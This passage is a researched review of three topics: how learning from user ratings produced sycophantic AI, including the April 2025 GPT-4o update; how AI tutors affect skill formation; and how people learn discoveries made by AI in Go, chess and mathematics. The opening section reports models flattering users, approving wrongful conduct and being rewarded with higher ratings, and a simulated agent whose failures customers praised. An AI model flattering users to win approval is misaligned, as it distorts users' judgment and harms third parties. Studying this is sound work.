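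Reading reactions correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had really changed their booking. Many sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed, and 80 percent of the conversations that the models learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23 to 4 percent in 30 days. Training on verified successes also lowered its overall score, to 13 percent, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for those that learned from customers' reactions. The models were very small and all the users were simulated, so the exact rates are weak evidence about commercial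 assistants.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of learning from users was an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic when it had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

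A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse what a model learns, even if users' tastes stay the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 2. If ratings make up 25 percent of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.25 points higher (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2). If they make up 40 percent, it scores 0.2 points lower (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2).

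The results of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not mention sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

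The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment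 by the people who built the model. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

### Why users approve of answers that harm them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often responses approved of what a user had done or planned to do. This form of sycophancy is harder to spot than agreement with a false statement. On everyday requests for advice, people approved 39 percent of the time. Eleven leading models did so 48 percent more often on average, which the paper's chart shows as a difference in percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models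 sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder describes a poster who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top commenter on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, those whose AI took their side were about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, half of the participants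 who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many described the AI as objective or fair. Participants trusted an answer less when they believed it came from an AI and not from a person, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't separate the harm done by approval from the benefit of being challenged. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and all the participants were in the United States.

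These results explain how users can give high ratings to harmful answers. Users rate an answer after it has influenced their judgment, so someone the AI has wrongly convinced that they were right will think the answer was accurate. Much of the harm also falls on people who don't rate the answer, such as a friend who never gets an apology. If developers train on these ratings, the next model will flatter more people, who will also rate its answers highly.

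Ratings from real use fit this account. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions, for example by confirming a belief in a conspiracy or scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of 1.5 million conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. The study can't show that users liked these conversations because of the harmful part, and some people may want to hand over decisions.

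### Remedies

One remedy is to measure satisfaction later, when users know how things turned out. Cursor's count of surviving edits works this way. Choosing a measure is harder for personal advice. Counting return visits can reward flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to come back. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the behaviour that distorts judgment also keeps people using the product. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding flattery would have to ask users whether they regretted acting on the advice, which takes longer and costs more.

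Another is to test for sycophancy separately, with questions whose proper answers don't depend on what users like. Hopkins and colleagues want such tests before release and independent monitoring afterwards. One test could measure approval rates, as Cheng and colleagues did. The GPT-4o episode suggests that poor results need to be able to stop a release, since OpenAI overrode a warning from its testers.

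Developers can also filter users' responses before training on them. Filtering made a large difference for Jin and colleagues, but the filter is usually another model with its own faults. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Filters can also discard good corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied cases from real conversations where only the revision made with the user's feedback had addressed the problem. A strong AI judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time when the larger of two models had written it, and 54 percent when the smaller one had.

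Kongsilp recommends trusting users' verdicts only where users can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where these exist. Developers can verify outcomes for bookings and for code that has to pass tests. Advice about a quarrel has no verified outcome, and the other person in the quarrel, who might object to the advice, never sees the conversation.

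## What people learn from AI tutors and assistants

Whether people learn from AI depends largely on how they use it. A student can ask a chatbot to explain an idea, set problems and correct her attempts, or she can ask it to do her homework.

Suppose a student has to work out 5/6 − 1/3. A chatbot tutor might ask which denominator the two fractions could share, then leave her to turn 1/3 into 2/6 and subtract. If she subtracts the tops and bottoms separately and writes 4/3, the chatbot can point out the mistake before she repeats it in ten more problems. But if it just replies "1/2", she gets the right answer without practising how to subtract fractions.

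Handing mental work to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, does little harm when people won't need the skill later. But an assistant often takes over the steps that build a skill, such as remembering a method, trying it, getting stuck and finding out why. AI can speed up learning by giving hints and quick corrections or slow it down by removing practice, and one conversation can do both.

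### Answers and hints

The best-known test of these two effects took place in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in its final form in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but did not directly reveal the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI or any other resources.

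Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same. So the hints prevented the harm, but students who received them did not learn measurably more than those who practiced without AI.

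Most GPT Base users just asked for the answer, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the answer was right only 51 percent of the time. Copying faulty solutions may partly explain why the students did badly.

A similar effect appeared with an assistant that had the correct solutions, so wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 participants in the United States. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the answer. After a series of problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and three more problems followed. The other participants worked without AI throughout.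 In the fraction experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, so the group without AI had both practice and correction.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved on the final test, with earlier AI help / without | Skipped on the final test, with earlier AI help / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
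| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check without knowing anything about fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 unaided participants and only six of the 191 with AI, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment using an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipped problems in that repeat was small enough to be due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

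Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence and offer two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. A simpler possibility is that some participants were annoyed. They had just lost a helpful tool without warning, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for skipping. The test came immediately after the AI was removed, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

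In the larger fractions experiment, participants also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the unaided group's 77 percent. This fits the results from Turkey, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They probably did, because participants who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89 percent. They had practiced in much the same way as the unaided group, so the 12-point difference must come mainly from chance or from differences in who chose not to use the assistant.

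### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The most encouraging large trial tested an AI tutor in ordinary lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the experiment, which covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan in advance. Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature designed for teaching, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued with standard lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

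In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had found before the teacher summed up. Gemini asked questions that helped students towards a solution in about 76 percent of its messages and gave solutions directly in only 2 percent. Only 5 percent of the conversations focused on getting answers, whereas most GPT Base users in Turkey had asked for little besides answers.

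Oxford MeasurEd, an outside organisation, wrote and administered mathematics tests before and after the trial. Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That conversion implies that students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

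Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 from the programme, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back.

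The trial tested Gemini as part of a package that also included lesson structure, work in pairs and new devices. Google and Fab AI say the teachers were essential to the result. The trial doesn't show what Gemini would do for a student using it alone at home. It also doesn't show that Gemini was better than other uses of the same lesson time, since the other classes got no new programme.

### Programmers learning a new library

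Adults at work often learn a skill because a task requires it, and finishing the task usually matters more to them than learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

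Programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors, which is probably how they learned to find them. Finding errors is also the skill people need most when they check code an AI has written.

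Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
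| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who spent longest on the tasks learned least, so time alone doesn't produce learning. The 12 people who used the assistant to understand Trio averaged about 69 percent, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who struggled with Trio from the start may have been more likely to keep asking the assistant for fixes.

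Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of their comparison group. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited participants online and asked them not to use outside help, but some may have ignored the request.

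### Losing a skill after learning it

People who already have a skill might also lose it through disuse. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

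Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

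Adenoma detection without AI declined after the centres introduced AI, by more than chance would easily explain. The study can't show that AI caused the decline, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Comparing these centres with others that had not introduced AI would have shown whether rates were falling anyway.

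Budzyń and colleagues report that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of AI-assisted examinations, a lower rate than the same centres had recorded without help before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, and if the system helps at all, lost skill doesn't easily explain it. The patients or the workload may also have changed, which would explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues think that reliance on AI may have lowered unassisted performance in earlier trials too, making AI look more useful than it was.

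Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final figure was no better than the first. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

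The less experienced doctors found more while the AI marked the spots, but did not clearly learn to find them unaided. The result for GPT Tutor was similar. The absence of a loss doesn't directly contradict Budzyń and colleagues, who tested doctors while they still used AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in that study may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would reflect attention more than skill, because a doctor used to AI help may look less carefully on days without it. The Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in its last phase.

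*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI held steady during the study, but add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Direct evidence that doctors lose skill remains scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured skill loss, the one from Poland.

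### The overall balance

Most published experiments have results more favourable to AI than the well-known negative ones. The economist David Deming argued in January 2026 that AI without guardrails harms learning, but became more optimistic after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reports broadly positive results in 49 of them, mixed or null results in 16 and negative results in 10.

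Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make such a count misleading. Deming therefore looked separately at the 14 studies that had certainly been preregistered, since a preregistered study is publicly listed before anyone knows its results. Nine of the 14 (64 percent) were positive, three were mixed or null, and two were negative. Of all 75 studies, 65 percent were positive.

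The match is reassuring but limited evidence. With only 14 studies, the count is compatible with a true share of positive results anywhere from about 35 to 87 percent. Deming also included studies of feedback and writing, which may measure something other than what people can do unaided. The count also doesn't reflect how large the benefits were.

Meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes from multiple studies, have found quite different effects in different subjects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of mathematics learning, estimates an effect of 0.50 standard deviations after adjusting for publication bias. The plausible range is 0.00 to 0.72, so a benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a much smaller effect on learning, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending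 on which single study is left out. Its tests found no sign of publication bias.

A teacher cannot predict the effect of a particular tool from either figure. Averages like these combine results from tutors that withhold answers and assistants that supply them, and they can include poorly designed studies, as the Deng meta-analysis does.

### Why the results differ

Deming's main explanation is that AI helps people who do their own thinking first and then use it as a tutor, critic or source of feedback. The delayed test by Contractor and Reyes fits this reasonably well. But the order may matter less than whether people do the thinking at all. The two programmers with the highest quiz scores had the assistant write the code first, then worked to understand it. Two people are too few to settle the question, and many others would probably have stopped once the code worked.

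Withholding answers can make people do the thinking, and it was enough to prevent the harm in Turkey. The larger benefit in Sierra Leone may have come from the lessons around the tool, because a teacher had set a goal, a partner was watching and the class would soon discuss the result. Consistent with this, *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (2025), another meta-analysis, found an average gain of 1.426 standard deviations when teachers supported students' use of AI and only 0.077 when they didn't. Teacher support plausibly helps, but a gain of 1.4 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 92nd percentile, which few educational programmes achieve. Other differences between the studies probably explain some of the gap between the two figures.

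The apparent benefit of an AI tutor also depends on what the comparison group received. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, compared hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors and with no help. People who saw ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent, and those without help gained about 2 percent. People also gained more from ChatGPT's hints than from the human ones in all four areas of mathematics tested, but not by enough to rule out chance. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from such differences between comparison groups. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, so an AI tutor that helped there might add less in a school where students already get regular individual help.

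The results may also depend on when people are tested. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes, when someone who has just solved a problem still remembers how. A week later, that advantage may have shrunk, or the extra practice may matter more. The trials also cover only short periods of use, from a quarter of an hour to a few months, so they provide little evidence about students who rely on AI throughout their schooling. Companies have records of AI use over much longer periods, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records show people using the abilities they already have, not whether they are developing new ones.

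Some plausible explanations for differences in learning outcomes have little support so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that outcomes did not reliably differ by how long students used AI, which chatbot they used, or whether the model was newer. Better models would help little if students used them to avoid the same work.

### Whether people notice

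People who use AI don't always know when they have learned little, as in the research on logical reasoning that Dolan described, so they may not realise that they need to go back and practise. Deming warns that letting AI think for you "creates the illusion of mastery". The illusion is easy to understand, since a page of correct answers looks the same whether the person or the AI worked them out.

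But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Before rating themselves, they had just spent half an hour with an unfamiliar library and taken a quiz on it, which probably made the gaps in their knowledge obvious. A student who hands in AI-assisted homework all term may not notice such gaps until the exam.

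Deming describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, in which students averaged 96 percent on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced that the final would be supervised and in person, and the average fell to 49 percent. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, so the drop doesn't measure how much the students had relied on AI. Many others dropped the course rather than take the final, and at least some of them presumably knew they had learned little.

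## Whether people can learn what only the machine knows

The AI tutors in the classroom trials taught material that human teachers already knew. Some AI systems have discovered things that nobody knew, by playing millions of games against themselves or by searching for proofs. People can benefit from such a discovery by using the system, but learning it themselves is harder because at first no teacher understands it well enough to explain it.

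Board games provide the best evidence, because the strongest programs play far better than any person and complete records of human play exist from before and after these programs appeared.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Other programs stronger than any human soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether human play had changed.

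To measure the quality of a move, they had a superhuman program, KataGo, choose its own best move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and

quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 51, the quality is 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so games that left known sequences sooner scored higher.

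The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the novel moves that first left known sequences were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an extra 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of beating an opponent who hasn't improved.

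Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help:

- About 40 percent of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60 percent also improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every recorded sequence. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
- Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.
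- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests rule out that players only recited long sequences. Players may still have memorised shorter ones, since a corner pattern learned from a program can be used in a game that is new as a whole. A player whose move differs from KataGo's choice may also have memorised it from another program. There was no comparison group, because professionals everywhere gained access to the programs at about the same time. But after 66 nearly flat years, it is unlikely that something else caused a rise just as the programs arrived.

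### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves the ideas behind the programs' moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero's network. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many familiar human concepts in the network, even though the program learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

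They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. If z is the activity of those units in a given position, the product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers collected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
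2. AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play. For each position, the researchers compared the line it chose with worse lines, and searched for the simplest v whose score was at least as high at every step of the chosen line. They reversed the comparison for plans that avoid something.
3. To check that a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
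4. To check that a concept was new, they tried to rebuild v from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1 percent of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of those that passed. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles involving the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

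| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Chess players already knew the parts of such plans, but Schut and colleagues argue that the combination was new.

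The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. Chance would still not easily explain the improvement, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were right.

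The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and so looked for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles first, much as they did with the software student.

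An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), suggests that such concepts are hard to learn because grandmasters can see the idea but do not trust it enough to act on it. One concept involved giving up material to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because Black could try to keep its extra material. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

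### Passing a discovery on

A discovery can outlast the machine only if the people who learned it can teach others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this in an online game with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. Players who avoided losses could earn up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400, which could earn 2,650 in total (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

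The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, and watched and copied that player's moves without knowing whether they came from a person or a program. Each player then solved new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

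Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it as a result. Of the 15 populations that started with programs, nine kept the strategy to the last generation and six lost it. In each later generation of these populations, 30 to 50 percent of people described deliberately accepting losses, so many understood the principle behind the moves they had copied. But these populations' average lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the programs to 229 in the last.

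A useful strategy can disappear by bad luck when few people are learning it. Suppose each generation has eight learners, and each learner has a 20 percent chance of picking up a difficult strategy. The chance that all eight fail is 17 percent (0.8⁸), so over four generations the strategy will die out in about half of such groups. With 20 learners per generation, it will die out in about 5 percent.

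Brinkmann and colleagues also ran simulations, in which strategies disappeared more often when they were hard to teach, when learners could not tell who was performing well, or when luck strongly affected scores. Their experiment avoided the last two problems by showing participants reliable average scores, and 87 percent chose the best performer available. People learning from AI in ordinary life often have no such scores.

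This kind of transmission may suit only a narrow range of discoveries. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help and could not learn those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The strategy in the main experiment was within human reach, since one person found it, but others missed it because they disliked losses and had only a few networks to practise on. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, may make discoveries that are beyond human reach. Brinkmann and colleagues note that these discoveries have not yet given scientists new intuitions, so people still depend on the program.

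### Having a proof and learning its idea

In mathematics, people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Someone who has learned the idea behind the proof can also simplify the proof, explain why it works or apply the idea to another problem. No study has tested mathematicians' understanding of AI proofs as Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters, so the evidence comes from what mathematicians have said and done since the proofs appeared.

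People have clearly learned from one discovery made by an AI system. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an arrangement that gives n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε > 0. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, puts ε at about 10⁻³⁸. Shortly afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin improved the construction to give about n^1.014 pairs.

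Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. That is good evidence of learning, but the technique may not have been the only thing that helped. Bloom had already thought about the problem a lot, and he remarked that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible". The unit-distance proof was also fairly easy to learn from. Its mathematical tools were already known and only their application was new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by mathematicians, notes that people had significantly improved the original proof.

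The Komlós conjecture holds that for any collection of vectors of length at most 1, one can add some and subtract the others so that every coordinate of the result stays below a fixed constant in absolute value. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes how an AI research agent proved it using a lot of advanced machinery. Much of that machinery was unnecessary for a proof without the best constant, and Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simplified version. Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof, and Nikhil Bansal explained how another approach differed from earlier failed attempts. Knowing which parts of a proof are unnecessary, and why earlier attempts failed, requires understanding it. But some of the later work also used AI, so the simplifications don't show what people could have done alone.

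People and AI systems can simplify each other's proofs. In *Nonlinear lower-tail large deviations at criticality* (2026), the mathematician David Conlon helped to simplify a proof that ChatGPT had produced on its own, and a later version of ChatGPT found a simpler way to do one of the human proofs.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems with many constraints. It implies that it is extremely hard, in general, to distinguish even cases where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from cases where hardly any can. A computer had checked the full proof in the formal language Lean, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs.

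Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a possible solution as a much longer string, so that a test can detect errors by checking only a few places. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the new construction achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought people had a lot to learn from the proof.

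Other mathematicians had similar trouble with the release. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 9 October that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a misplaced minus sign. Chaim Goodman-Strauss said that a paper on three-dimensional tiles contained new ideas but was needlessly hard to read, and Daniel Litt suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data". Formal checking helps with errors, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, and the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

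By the end of October, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) had isolated the main new device in the Unique Games proof. The device adds a kind of noise that rarely changes the value of a correctly encoded solution, but that sufficiently complex families of linear tests detect at least one time in eight. This lets the proof use an existing theorem unchanged. People can now state what the construction does, a first step towards using it elsewhere. Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. If somebody finds one, mathematicians may understand why the conjecture is true without learning much from the machine's construction.

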